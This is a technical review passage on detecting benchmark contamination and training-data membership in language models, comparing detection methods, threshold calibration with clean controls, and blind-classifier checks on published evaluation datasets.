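| Outlier score below −0.20 | 27% | 29% | 16% | 15% |
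| Outlier score below −0.17 | 47% | 50% | 32% | 34% |
| Outlier score below −0.15 | 61% | 63% | 47% | 47% |

Under the first rule, Qwen2's rate for the questions left out is close to chance, with 28 flags where about 21 would be expected. LLaMA2's is nearly five times the chance rate. The difference remained with more training, and after ten passes the rates were 15% and 5%.

Qwen2's flag rate was 16% across all 1,000 questions, half of which were in its extra training. LLaMA2's flag rate was higher, at 20%, on MMLU questions left out of its extra training. An auditor who used a flag rate above 18% as the test for contamination would therefore judge the LLaMA2 set contaminated but not the Qwen2 set.

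Some of the 20% may be true positives. MMLU was already public when Meta trained LLaMA2, so its pretraining data may have included some of these questions. Memorisation would account for the whole excess over 4.2% only if the model had memorised the published option order of about 16% of the questions. Natural option orders are another possible cause.

The two runs also differ in model, dataset and language at once, so we can't tell from them which of these mattered most. The experiments by Hidayat and colleagues, described in the previous section, used the same four models on different datasets. The flag rate for items left out of the extra training was near chance on HellaSwag and far above it on MMLU, so the dataset alone can evidently make a large difference.

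The outlier rule did worse, flagging trained and untrained questions at almost the same rate after one pass, so the flag rate depended mainly on the threshold. Moving the threshold from −0.20 to −0.15 raised the rate for Qwen2's untrained questions from 16% to 47%.

Ni and colleagues suggest using a threshold closer to zero when a model has made few passes through the data. In their results for LLaMA2 after two passes, moving the threshold from −0.20 to −0.15 raised accuracy from 57.0% to 59.7% but also raised the false-positive rate from 24% to 59%. Accuracy improved only because half of the test questions were in the training data and the new threshold caught many more of them. On a benchmark with few contaminated items, most of the additional flags would be wrong.

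More training separated the trained questions from the untrained ones. After ten passes, the −0.20 threshold flagged 87% of trained and 26% of untrained questions for LLaMA2, and 92% and 22% for Qwen2. The published leaderboard of 35 models uses the same threshold for all benchmarks with four options. At these error rates, a flag rate of 20% on that leaderboard could come entirely from questions the model had never trained on.

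### FiMMIA: rescaling the scores and training a classifier

If offsets and spreads differ, one response is to rescale the scores separately for each dataset and model. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, do this for models that take images, video or audio along with text. They leave the final decision to a trained classifier. Their method has these steps:

1. Make 24 altered copies of an item's text, six by each of four methods: masking words and having a language model fill the gaps, deleting tokens, duplicating text, and swapping tokens. The image, video or audio stays the same.
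2. Compute the model's loss on the original and on each copy, and subtract the copy's loss from the original's. (This reverses the sign of the difference score.)
3. Use a separate model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract the copy's embedding from the original's.
4. Standardise the loss differences by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, both calculated for that dataset and that model.
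5. Give each standardised loss difference, with its embedding difference, to a small neural network that estimates the probability that the model trained on the item.
6. Average the 24 probabilities.

The network was trained on examples with known answers. Each example contained losses from one of two versions of the same model, either the original or a copy fine-tuned on the benchmark data. Both versions were run on the same items, and the network learned to tell which one had produced the losses.

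In Emelyanov and colleagues' experiment, the same items appear with both labels, so a detector can't separate members from non-members using the text alone. In collections such as WikiMIA, members and non-members are different texts, and a detector can separate them by subject or date without detecting any memorisation. Emelyanov and colleagues found the same fault in several image collections. On one of them, a simple classifier that used only image features, with no access to the model under test, reached an AUC of 0.991, against 0.942 for the best published attack.

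The design also has a weakness, because fine-tuning both exposes the model to particular items and adapts it to the benchmark's language, subject and answer format. This adaptation could change the model's losses on similar questions it has never seen. A stricter test would score unseen items from the same benchmark with the fine-tuned version, much as Ni and colleagues did with the 500 questions they left out.

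Emelyanov and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have changed their models unusually strongly and made detection easier, because their 18 datasets were in Russian and few of the models had been developed with a focus on Russian. They also fine-tuned only with low-rank adapters, small sets of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. Pretraining or full fine-tuning might leave a different trace.

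### What standardising can and cannot remove

Standardising removes the offset, but it also removes any memorisation effect shared by all the items. Benchmark A, for example, has an offset of 0.05 and a spread of 0.10. Its items' average score is 0.05 if the model has seen none of them and 0.15 if it has memorised all of them. Subtracting the average leaves a mean of zero in both cases, and a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations then flags 6.7% of the items either way.

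Partial contamination has some effect on individual scores. If the model has memorised half of benchmark A, the same standardised threshold flags about 12% of the memorised items and 1.5% of the others. This gives the auditor a somewhat better list of suspicious items, but the overall flag rate is still 6.7%, so it doesn't indicate how many items the model memorised.

So when A and B are both clean, a detector that used only a threshold on standardised loss differences would no longer flag B and pass A. It would also miss the contamination if the model had completely memorised either one.

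FiMMIA's classifier has more information than this. Standardising removes a shift or rescaling that applies equally to every loss difference, but not a change in their pattern. If memorisation makes copies with swaps much harder to predict and copies with deletions only slightly harder, that contrast remains. The embedding differences probably help the classifier recognise how a copy was altered, so it could learn such a pattern. This may be one reason the classifier works well on the model it was trained on.

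The high scores may have another explanation. Emelyanov and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation "for each model", but they don't say whether the fine-tuned version has its own. If they used the original version's values for both, the shared memorisation effect would remain after standardisation and be easy to detect. An auditor who downloads a model usually couldn't do the same, because they would have no clean version from which to calculate the values.

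To separate the offset from a shared memorisation effect, the auditor needs a reference set of unseen items from outside the benchmark. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) sets the strict condition that, without contamination, someone who saw only an item's text should be unable to guess whether it came from the benchmark or the reference set. Braun notes that most benchmarks have no reference set that meets this condition.

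### From one model to another

Emelyanov and colleagues also tested each detector on models other than the one it was trained on. Some of the results are below, with AUCs converted from percentages.

| Detector trained on | Tested on | Input | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | The same model | Images | 0.962 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images | 0.880 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Images | 0.902 |
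| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma-3-4b | Images | 0.658 |
| Llama3-LLaVA-NeXT-8B | Gemma-3-4b | Images | 0.991 |
| Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2-VL-7B | Images | 0.715 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Video | 0.637 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-DPO | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Video | 0.536 |
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 0.613 |

According to the paper's text, every AUC exceeds 0.65, but four in its tables don't. The lowest is 0.536, hardly better than chance.

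Model family explains only part of the pattern. The detector trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B did poorly on Gemma-3-4b, but the one trained on the Llama-based model did better on Gemma-3-4b than on the model it was trained on. Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. On video, detectors trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B had AUCs above 0.91 on both LLaVA models, but detectors trained on those two models did badly on Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

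The two LLaVA video models differ in their post-training, because the DPO version was also trained on people's preferences. A detector trained on either model worked perfectly on the other. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the detector trained on the ordinary version had an AUC of 0.715, and the one trained on the DPO version had an AUC of 0.562.

A low AUC is a worse problem than a misplaced threshold. In the example of benchmarks A and B, the scores ranked items equally well on both, and a different threshold for each would have solved the problem. With an AUC of 0.536, the detector barely ranks exposed cases above unexposed ones, so no threshold would separate the two well.

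A detector with a respectable AUC can still perform very poorly at a strict threshold. The detector trained on Qwen2-VL-7B had almost the same AUC on Gemma-3-4b (0.777) as on the Llama-based model (0.780). At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 7.2% of the exposed cases on Gemma and 30.6% on the Llama-based model.

However, at least one of the published true-positive rates must be wrong. For the pair with an AUC of 0.536, the paper gives a true-positive rate of 60% at a false-positive rate of 5%. A detector with those rates would have an AUC of at least 0.57, because its true-positive rate can't fall below 60% as the threshold becomes more lenient.

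### Comparing FiMMIA with MM-Detect

Emelyanov and colleagues then compared FiMMIA with MM-Detect, Song and colleagues' method for models that process images and text. MM-Detect uses the model's answers instead of its losses. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so that the correct answer moves. For picture captions, it translates the caption into Chinese and back, hides important words in both versions, and asks the model to fill them in. The score is the accuracy after the change minus the accuracy before it, in percentage points. A model that relies on memorised wording should do worse after the change, so a negative score suggests contamination.

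To compare FiMMIA with MM-Detect, Emelyanov and colleagues trained FiMMIA on the Russian data with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then applied it to three English benchmarks and four other models without retraining. They presumed a leak wherever MM-Detect's score was below zero. They did not set a matching cut-off for FiMMIA's flag rate, so the last three columns of the table show whether the two methods agree if a benchmark counts as leaked above a flag rate of 5%, 10% or 20%.

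| Benchmark | Model | FiMMIA flag rate | MM-Detect score | Agree at 5% | Agree at 10% | Agree at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Phi-3-vision | 0% | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COCO | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0% | −1.9 | No | No | No |
| COCO | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 58% | −0.6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| COCO | fuyu-8b | 22% | 1.0 | No | No | No |
| MMStar | Phi-3-vision | 6% | 3.2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| MMStar | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0% | 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
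| MMStar | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 13% | 2.8 | No | No | Yes |
| MMStar | fuyu-8b | 1.1% | −1.2 | No | No | No |
| ScienceQA | Phi-3-vision | 10% | 0.7 | No | Yes | Yes |
| ScienceQA | Qwen-VL-Chat | 0% | 0.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ScienceQA | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21% | 1.3 | No | No | No |
| ScienceQA | fuyu-8b | 19% | −0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |

The methods agree in 5 of the 12 cases at a cut-off of 5%, and in 7 at both 10% and 20%. Raising the cut-off from 10% to 20% changes which 7 cases they agree on, adding LLaVA on MMStar and removing fuyu on ScienceQA.

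FiMMIA flags more than 10% of items in two of the four cases where MM-Detect's score is negative, though Emelyanov and colleagues say it does so in most of them and describe the results as "almost entirely in agreement". A detector that never flagged anything would agree with MM-Detect in 8 of the 12 cases, more than FiMMIA does at any of these cut-offs.

Zero is also a poor threshold for MM-Detect. Song and colleagues trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with and without benchmark data to see what scores to expect. Without the added data, the score was about 0 on ScienceQA but −0.9 on NoCaps, another caption benchmark. A version trained without COCO captions scored −0.6 on COCO. A threshold of zero would therefore flag both caption benchmarks as contaminated for models that had not trained on them. Versions trained on the test items scored between −2.1 and −3.4 on ScienceQA and between −3.4 and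 −6.1 on NoCaps.

The same offset appears when the comparison uses accuracy instead of loss. Translating a caption into Chinese and back makes its missing words harder to guess even for a model that has never seen the caption, while shuffling the options of a multiple-choice question barely lowers an unexposed model's accuracy. Song and colleagues therefore use separate cut-offs, and a minor leak starts at −0.2 for multiple-choice questions and at −1.1 for captions. With these cut-offs, LLaVA's −0.6 on COCO no longer counts as a leak, and agreement with FiMMIA at a flag rate of 10% falls from 7 cases to 6.

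The scores are also noisy. On 1,000 COCO captions, LLaVA went from right to wrong on 19.0% and from wrong to right on 18.4%, for a score of −0.6. If the items are independent, the standard error is √((0.190 + 0.184)/1,000), or 1.9 percentage points. By the same calculation, all four negative scores in the table are within one standard error of zero. The presumed leaks could therefore be due to chance, so whether FiMMIA agrees with them is weak evidence of how well it works.

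FiMMIA's flag rates vary by model. Qwen-VL-Chat has 0% on all three benchmarks, while LLaVA has 58%, 13% and 21%. LLaVA's usual training data includes captions from COCO's training set, so its 58% on the COCO validation captions may reflect real exposure to closely related text. But the detector was trained on a different model and language, and it may tend to classify LLaVA's scores as exposed even for items LLaVA hasn't seen. Separating these two explanations would require flag rates for items that each model is known not to have seen.

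## Setting a threshold for the case at hand

Offsets and spreads vary with the model, the benchmark and the way of making copies, so an auditor has to set the threshold for each combination. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what the auditor must know beforehand.

### Zero

The simplest rule flags every item with a difference score above zero. It requires no data beyond the benchmark, but it flags half of all unseen items even when the offset is zero. On the example benchmarks A to D from the previous section, it would flag 69%, 93%, 60% and 31% of unseen items.

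*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) uses a cut-off of zero in a different test, CoDeC. The test computes an item's average log-probability alone and again after another item from the same dataset. The extra item usually raises the log-probability if the dataset is new to the model, but can lower it if the model has memorised the dataset. A dataset's score is the share of its items whose log-probability changes by less than zero, meaning that it falls.

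Zawalski and colleagues present the method as needing no calibration for each model or dataset, and it separated training datasets from unseen ones almost perfectly on 13 models. However, some unseen datasets scored as high as 60%, for instance because their items were so varied that the added item acted as noise. They therefore advise comparing several models on the same dataset and treating a score alone as a red flag only if it is above 80%. The method fixes the cut-off for each item at zero, but the auditor still has to choose one for the dataset.

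### The best F1 on labelled items

An auditor who has some known members and non-members can choose the threshold that classifies them best. A common measure is F1, which Ye and colleagues used with PAC:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 gives no credit for clearing non-members, so the best threshold depends on how common members are among the labelled items.

Suppose the auditor has labelled items from benchmark A, where the loss gap averages 0.05 for non-members and 0.15 for members, with a standard deviation of 0.10 in each group. If half the items are members, F1 is highest at a threshold of about 0.04, which catches 86% of members but also flags 54% of non-members. If a tenth are members, the best threshold is about 0.16, which catches 46% of members and flags 14% of non-members. The best threshold for the same detector therefore depends on the share of members,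 which the auditor of a real benchmark doesn't know.

Labels are also hard to get for the benchmark itself. A threshold set on labelled items from another dataset will reflect that dataset's offset.

### A target false-positive rate from clean controls

It is easier to find items that the model has certainly not seen than items that it certainly has. With enough of these clean controls, an auditor can set the threshold to give a chosen false-positive rate, α:

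1. Choose α, and fix the model, the way of making copies, the number of copies and the formula for the score.
2. Collect n clean controls of the same kind as the benchmark items.
3. Make copies of each control and score it exactly as for the benchmark items.
4. Sort the n scores in ascending order and take the one at position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up. This is the threshold.
5. Flag a benchmark item only if its score is strictly above the threshold.

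With 99 controls and an α of 5%, the position is 100 × 0.95, so the threshold is the 95th score, or the fifth highest. As with the rank score, an unseen item that is exchangeable with the controls is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among them. It therefore has a 5% chance of landing in the top five, where the auditor flags it.

The argument doesn't require the offset to be zero, because the controls have the same offset as the benchmark's unseen items. With many controls, the procedure would give these thresholds for the four example benchmarks:

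| Benchmark | Threshold | Flag rate if unseen | Flag rate if fully memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 5% | 26% |
| B | 0.31 | 5% | 26% |
| C | 0.38 | 5% | 13% |
| D | 0.11 | 5% | 26% |

The fixed threshold of 0.20 flagged between 0.6% and 31% of unseen items on the same benchmarks. Calibration makes the false-positive rates equal, but not the true-positive rates. C's scores are noisier, so the detector misses more of its memorised items.

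### How many controls

The 5% is an average over all the sets of controls the auditor might have drawn. One set may happen to contain several unusually high scores, which makes the threshold too strict, and another may contain none.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, work out how much this matters. If the scores are independent and continuous, the realised false-positive rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters K and n+1−K, where K is the threshold's position counted from the top. When (n+1)α is a whole number, its standard deviation is

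√(α(1−α)/(n+2))

For 99 controls and an α of 5%, the standard deviation of the realised false-positive rate is √(0.05 × 0.95/101), or about 2.2 percentage points. The table shows the range that contains the realised rate for 95% of control sets.

| Target rate | Controls | Threshold | Range of the realised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99 | 5th highest | 1.7% to 10.0% |
| 5% | 1,999 | 100th highest | 4.1% to 6.0% |
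| 0.1% | 999 | Highest | 0.003% to 0.37% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5th highest | 0.032% to 0.205% |

An auditor who uses 99 controls and aims for a 5% false-positive rate could expect between 17 and 100 false flags on a benchmark of 1,000 unseen items.

A target false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls. With fewer, the procedure flags nothing, because even an item that outscores every control is not unusual enough. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest control score, and the standard deviation of the realised false-positive rate is as large as the target. If the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, the standard deviation is roughly 1/√K of the target. Reducing it to a tenth of the target therefore takes a K of about 100, which means about 100,000 controls for a 0.1% target.

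An auditor with few controls can instead use a stricter threshold than the target false-positive rate requires. With 99 controls, setting the threshold at the second-highest control score keeps the actual false-positive rate at or below 5% for about 96% of control sets, but it misses more members.

### The same target at two text lengths

Cooper and colleagues applied this procedure to a different score, the probability that a model will reproduce a passage. They gave the OLMo 2 32B model 50 tokens of a Wikipedia article and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 10 or 50 tokens. The members were 5,000 passages from articles dated between January 2021 and the end of 2023, when the training data ended. The controls were 5,000 passages from articles dated 2024.

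For a target of 0.1%, the threshold was 0.95 at 10 tokens and 0.0000089 at 50 tokens. Short continuations, such as the end of a stock phrase, are often predictable even in text the model has never seen, so only near-certainty counts as evidence. The model almost never assigns a probability as high as one in 100,000 to the exact wording of an unseen 50-token passage.

A fixed threshold on average loss per token would also treat the two lengths very differently, because the two thresholds correspond to average losses of about 0.005 and 0.23.

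Some of the controls turned out to be training text. Articles dated 2024 can reuse older passages, and the researchers found that 12 of the 5,000 controls (0.24%) contained text from before the cut-off, including the two with the highest scores. At the strictest setting, where the highest control score is the threshold, the share of members above it, minus the target rate, was 0.44%. Removing the 12 controls raised the difference to 3.06%, so they had hidden most of the memorisation that the test could detect.

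An auditor should search for the highest-scoring controls online before using them, and should remove one only if independent evidence shows that its text is older than it looks. Removing controls merely because they score high would lower the threshold and produce false flags.

### Where clean controls come from

Items written after the model's training data ended are the most widely available controls. For a benchmark based on professional exams, these could be questions from a later year's exam. Post-training may have used data from after the stated cut-off date, so the items should be newer than the model's release if possible. However, later questions may cover new subjects or follow a new format.

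Held-back items avoid this if someone chose them at random. Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, use both held-back items and items separated by date. To test models trained on the Pile, they take scientific papers from its official validation and test sets as non-members. For books, they have to rely on dates, so they use 60 books from 2023 as non-members and 105 classics from 2021 or earlier as presumed members. The papers are much closer to exchangeable than the books. A benchmark's creators can provide held-back items by keeping a random part of the benchmark private.

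If no benchmark items were held back, the original authors may be able to write new ones. Cooper and colleagues did something similar for books, pairing four that were in Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors. They used the highest score in each newer book as the threshold for the older one, after removing quotations from earlier works, such as the lines from Poe's "The Raven" that recur in the control for *The Hunger Games*. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, even though the model, passage length and scoring method were the same.

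Using a language model to write the controls is risky because altering machine-written text can lower its probability more than altering human text does (see the section on augmented versions). That would raise the controls' scores and therefore the threshold, which would hide contamination.

A difference in style between the controls and the benchmark can also bring back the error that calibration was meant to remove. Suppose an auditor tests benchmark B, whose offset is 0.15, using controls in a plainer style that have an offset of 0.05. The controls give a threshold of 0.21, which flags 26% of B's unseen items instead of the intended 5%. Adding more controls in the same style would only make the estimate of the wrong threshold more precise.

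Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how much ignoring such differences weakens detection. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with extra documents inserted. From each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents, they inserted one at random and held back the other. They scored each document by comparing its loss in this model with its loss in the official version, which had not trained on the insertions. Among documents inserted once, a single threshold for scientific papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts detected 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, while separate thresholds for each kind of text detected 16.5%.

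They also found that training the model on other papers made the held-back papers more predictable, by 0.042 per token on average. Inserting a paper itself added a smaller gain of 0.023. Controls from a different field would not have shown the shared gain, so an auditor would have mistaken it for memorisation. Comparing an item with its own copies should cancel part of such a gain, since the copies belong to the same field, but controls of the same kind are still safer.

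The text-only classifier described earlier can reveal a poor match before the auditor runs the model. Shihab and colleagues applied this check to six of their own comparisons, in which members and non-members came from different collections, and all six failed. They then split a single collection at random and trained on one half, which made the two groups comparable by design.

### Rank p-values and lists of flagged items

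The rank score compares an item only with its own copies, so it needs no controls. But its threshold is valid only if the original and its copies are exchangeable, which is doubtful when the copies reorder the answer options of an MMLU question.

Running the same test on clean controls would expose the problem but might not solve it. If the published order ranks first in 30% of controls, even the strictest rank threshold flags 30% of unseen items. The auditor would instead have to set a threshold on the size of the log-probability gap and calibrate it on the controls.

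An auditor can also rank an item's score among those of the controls:

p = (1 + number of controls with a score at or above the item's) / (n + 1)

Flagging items with p at or below α gives the same result as the five-step procedure. The p-values are useful when the auditor wants to publish a list of suspicious items and limit the share of them that are flagged wrongly. A 5% false-positive rate doesn't limit that share. If a benchmark has 1,000 items and the model has seen only 20, the list will include about 49 items the model hasn't seen and at most 20 that it has.

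Niu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for such lists. It sorts the p-values of all m items from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × q/m, and flags the first r items. On average, non-members then make up at most a share q of the flagged items. Niu and colleagues prove that this bound holds even though all the p-values depend on the same controls, provided the controls and unseen items are exchangeable. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach.

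The procedure also needs many controls. With 99 controls, no p-value can be below 0.01, so for 1,000 items and a q of 10%, the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 100 items outscored every control.

*Provable Joint Decontamination for Benchmarking Multiple Large Language Models* (2026) calibrates on known members rather than non-members in order to select a subset of a benchmark that is probably clean for every model being compared.

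### The threshold that changes the score most

If contamination matters because it inflates benchmark scores, that inflation might indicate where to set the threshold. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, using 13 benchmarks and seven old Llama 1 and Pythia models. They had access to the training data, so they scored each item by how much of its text appeared there, not by loss.

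For each possible threshold, they removed the flagged items and calculated the estimated performance gain, which is accuracy on the whole benchmark minus accuracy on the remaining items. They divided the gain by the standard error for the number of remaining items and chose the threshold with the highest ratio.

Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 questions correctly. One threshold flags 200 items and leaves 800 with an accuracy of 66%, so the gain is 4 points, the standard error is 1.62 and the ratio of gain to standard error is 2.47. A looser threshold flags 500 items and leaves 500 with an accuracy of 65%. The gain rises to 5 points, but the standard error rises to 2.05 and the ratio falls to 2.44, so the method selects the first threshold.

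The best thresholds varied more between benchmarks than between models. With the same measure of overlap, they were 0.08 or 0.09 for the four Llama models on MMLU, but between 0.13 and 0.23 on TriviaQA. Singh and colleagues therefore recommended choosing a threshold for each model and benchmark.

The method needs no clean controls, but it can mistake easy questions for contaminated ones, because removing easy questions lowers a model's accuracy whether or not it has seen them. Singh and colleagues warn that a search over unsuitable measures may favour those that flag easy items. This error is probably more likely with scores based on loss, because a model that knows the answer to a question also tends to have lower loss on its text. The method is also unreliable when nearly all or nearly none of the items are flagged, and it counts contamination that didn't improve the score as a false positive.

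Wei and colleagues tried the method with a loss-based score on the Hubble models. In their simulated benchmarks, 30% of items were contaminated, but the method usually flagged about 60% of all items.

### Planting test items in the training data

Wei and colleagues propose that developers calibrate detectors by adding randomly chosen test items to the training data a known number of times and holding others back. Comparing the model's scores on the two groups after training shows how exposure affects that particular model.

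To turn a score into a probability of membership, they use Platt scaling, which fits the two numbers a and b in

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score + b))

For benchmark A, with equal numbers of planted and held-back items, the best fit is a = 10 and b = −1. A difference score of 0.20 then means a 73% probability of membership. On benchmark B, where b would be −2, the same score means a 50% probability.

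These probabilities hold only if members are as common in the benchmark as in the calibration set. If only a tenth of A's items were members, a score of 0.20 would mean a probability of 23%, so the auditor has to adjust for the likely contamination rate or choose a threshold some other way.

Wei and colleagues used the probabilities to correct benchmark scores by giving less weight to items that the model had probably memorised. They then compared the corrected scores with the accuracy of the uncontaminated twin. The table shows the typical error on MMLU in percentage points, by the number of times each contaminated item appeared in the training data.

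| Method | Once | 16 times | 64 or 256 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.8 | 6.4 | 13.1 |
| Threshold that changes the score most | 7.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| Weights from planted items | 1.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| The same, plus an estimate of difficulty | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The last method uses another language model to estimate whether the model under test would have answered a question correctly without having seen it in training. The performance-based threshold did well on heavily contaminated MMLU items, but on PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, it did worse than no correction at every level of exposure.

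Under heavy contamination, calibration needed only about ten planted items, spread over different numbers of repetitions, to fit the weights. Planting Wikipedia passages worked almost as well as planting MMLU items, with an error of 5.5 points compared with 4.7. But for items seen only once, which score much like unseen ones, calibrating on Wikipedia passages instead of MMLU items raised the error from 1.8 points to 3.6.

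These results are for loss-based scores without augmented copies, so a developer would have to fit the difference score separately. The approach also depends on the developer's cooperation. If developers published which items they planted and which they held back, outsiders could use the held-back items as clean controls, which would be comparable to the planted ones because the items were split at random.

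## Testing the detector where the training data is known

Few auditors can get a developer to plant test items, but anyone can try out a detector on a model whose training data is public, such as the Pythia and OLMo models. A trial has four steps:

1. Choose a model with published training data that resembles the model under audit in size and training.
2. Draw members and non-members from the same source, so that they differ only in whether the model trained on them.
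3. Train a "blind" classifier, which reads the texts but never queries the model, to tell the two groups apart. Its AUC on new texts should be about 0.5.
4. Run the detector with the copies, score and threshold planned for the audit, and measure its AUC and both error rates.

The second step is the hardest, and Braun describes three ways to do it. A random split before training gives an exact match, but only someone who controls the training can make one. A benchmark's owners can commission a matching benchmark, such as GSM1k, which was written to match GSM8K in how often people solve the problems, the number of solution steps and the size of the answers. The tester can also use a held-out part of the training collection, as Niu and colleagues did with the Pile, although some parts of the Pile drift over time.

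If the blind classifier is only guessing, its AUC should be close to 0.5, but how close depends on the sample size. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the AUC will usually be between 0.475 and 0.525. With 150 of each, the range is about 0.43 to 0.57.

### What blind classifiers found

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, ran this check on eight published collections that researchers had used to evaluate detectors. A simple blind classifier beat the best published result on all eight. The table gives the percentage of members detected on five of them.

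| Collection | How the two groups differ | Non-members flagged | Best detector | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Articles from before 2017 and after 2022 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific papers | All earlier months against March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers | February against March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | Original against translated captions | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
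| Project Gutenberg books | Added to the site before and after February 2019 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The classifiers were crude. On WikiMIA, one checked whether every date in a text fell before 2023, which caught 52.3% of members, and another counted words. For the scientific papers, the researchers used the years of the works each paper cites. Even a gap of one month was detectable, because papers from March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as papers from the month before.

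Careful matching did not always help. The non-members' captions in LAION-MI were translated into English to resemble the members' captions. But the translation software almost never produced stray Russian letters or non-breaking spaces, so these characters identified members. The Gutenberg members and non-members were books from the same period, but the site had changed the file extension in its prefaces from .htm to .html, which also distinguished the two groups.

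This means that success on these collections is not evidence of memorisation, and that includes the WikiMIA results for PAC and the scaled difference score reported earlier. The detectors may still have found some memorisation, because the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples, which most detectors don't have, and on three of the eight collections they scored only 0.003 to 0.034 higher in AUC.

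Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) extended the check to images in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*. They trained a small image classifier on 300 pictures from a collection whose members were about a decade older than its non-members. The classifier's AUC was 0.991, while the best of the detectors they tried, across four models, reached 0.955. They then built one collection in which the models had trained on every image and another in which they had trained on none. The best detector still separated the two halves of each, with AUCs of 0.909 and 0.905. This is stronger evidence than a blind classifier outscoring the detectors, because it shows that the detectors themselves were picking up differences between the pictures. On random splits of the real training data, the detectors did only slightly better than chance.

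The similar check by Emelyanov and colleagues, described earlier, separated members from non-members in four image collections but not in LAION-MI. Their classifier, which used simple measures of texture and shape, caught 1.1% of LAION-MI members at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is no better than chance. Das and colleagues had caught 8.9% on the same collection using the captions. A blind classifier uses only the features its builder gives it, so an AUC near 0.5 doesn't prove that the groups match.

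Another check keeps the detector and replaces the model. *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which deals with models for tables of data, runs the same test on a model that trained on none of the items. Accuracy counts as evidence only where it exceeds what the test reaches on that model. This check suits detectors that use augmented items because it tests the difference score itself. For example, GPT-2 is older than MMLU, so if its difference scores separate MMLU items from the clean controls, the controls are a poor match.

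### CheckMIABench: before and after a checkpoint

Developers usually shuffle the training text before feeding it to the model, so at any point in the first pass, the text the model has seen and the text still to come are random samples of the same collection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, used this to get well-matched groups. They took Pythia models saved at step 97,000 of 143,000, near the end of the first pass through the Pile, and drew members from the text used before that step and non-members from the text used after it. The method needs saved intermediate versions of the model and the exact training order, which the developers of Llama and Qwen don't publish.

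Four blind classifiers had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505. The researchers then ran six detectors on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The detectors' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with standard errors of about 0.013, and none was significantly above chance.

None of the six methods compares a text with altered copies (one, MoPe, makes small changes to the model instead), so the study doesn't measure the difference score directly. But raw loss was among the six, and its AUC was never above 0.513, so a single exposure among the Pile's varied texts evidently left very little signal for any loss-based score to detect. Wang and colleagues note that some kinds of text, such as program code, may still be easier to detect.

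### OLMo-Detect: results by training stage

The OLMo-Detect benchmark includes augmentation-based scores. Shi and colleagues chose members and non-members from nine parts of OLMo 2's training data and matched them on word frequencies and, where possible, on date and quality. A blind classifier based on word counts had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.52. The texts come from three stages: pretraining on a broad collection, mid-training on a smaller and more selective one, and post-training. The table gives AUCs averaged over four models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

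| Score | Pretraining | Mid-training | Post-training | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Loss adjusted for how far the text compresses | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Neighbourhood attack (altered copies) | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| PAC (altered copies) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Average of 15 detectors | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

Altered copies brought little or no benefit here. The neighbourhood attack did worse than raw loss at every stage, and PAC did about as well as raw loss overall. But in Mattern and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the copies raised the AUC on news summaries from 0.64 to 0.79. One possible reason is that imperfect copies add noise, which matters more when the trace of training is weak.

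Across all stages, the neighbourhood attack's AUC rose from 0.56 on the smallest model to 0.63 on the largest, and PAC's rose from 0.61 to 0.69, though PAC gained little beyond 13 billion parameters.

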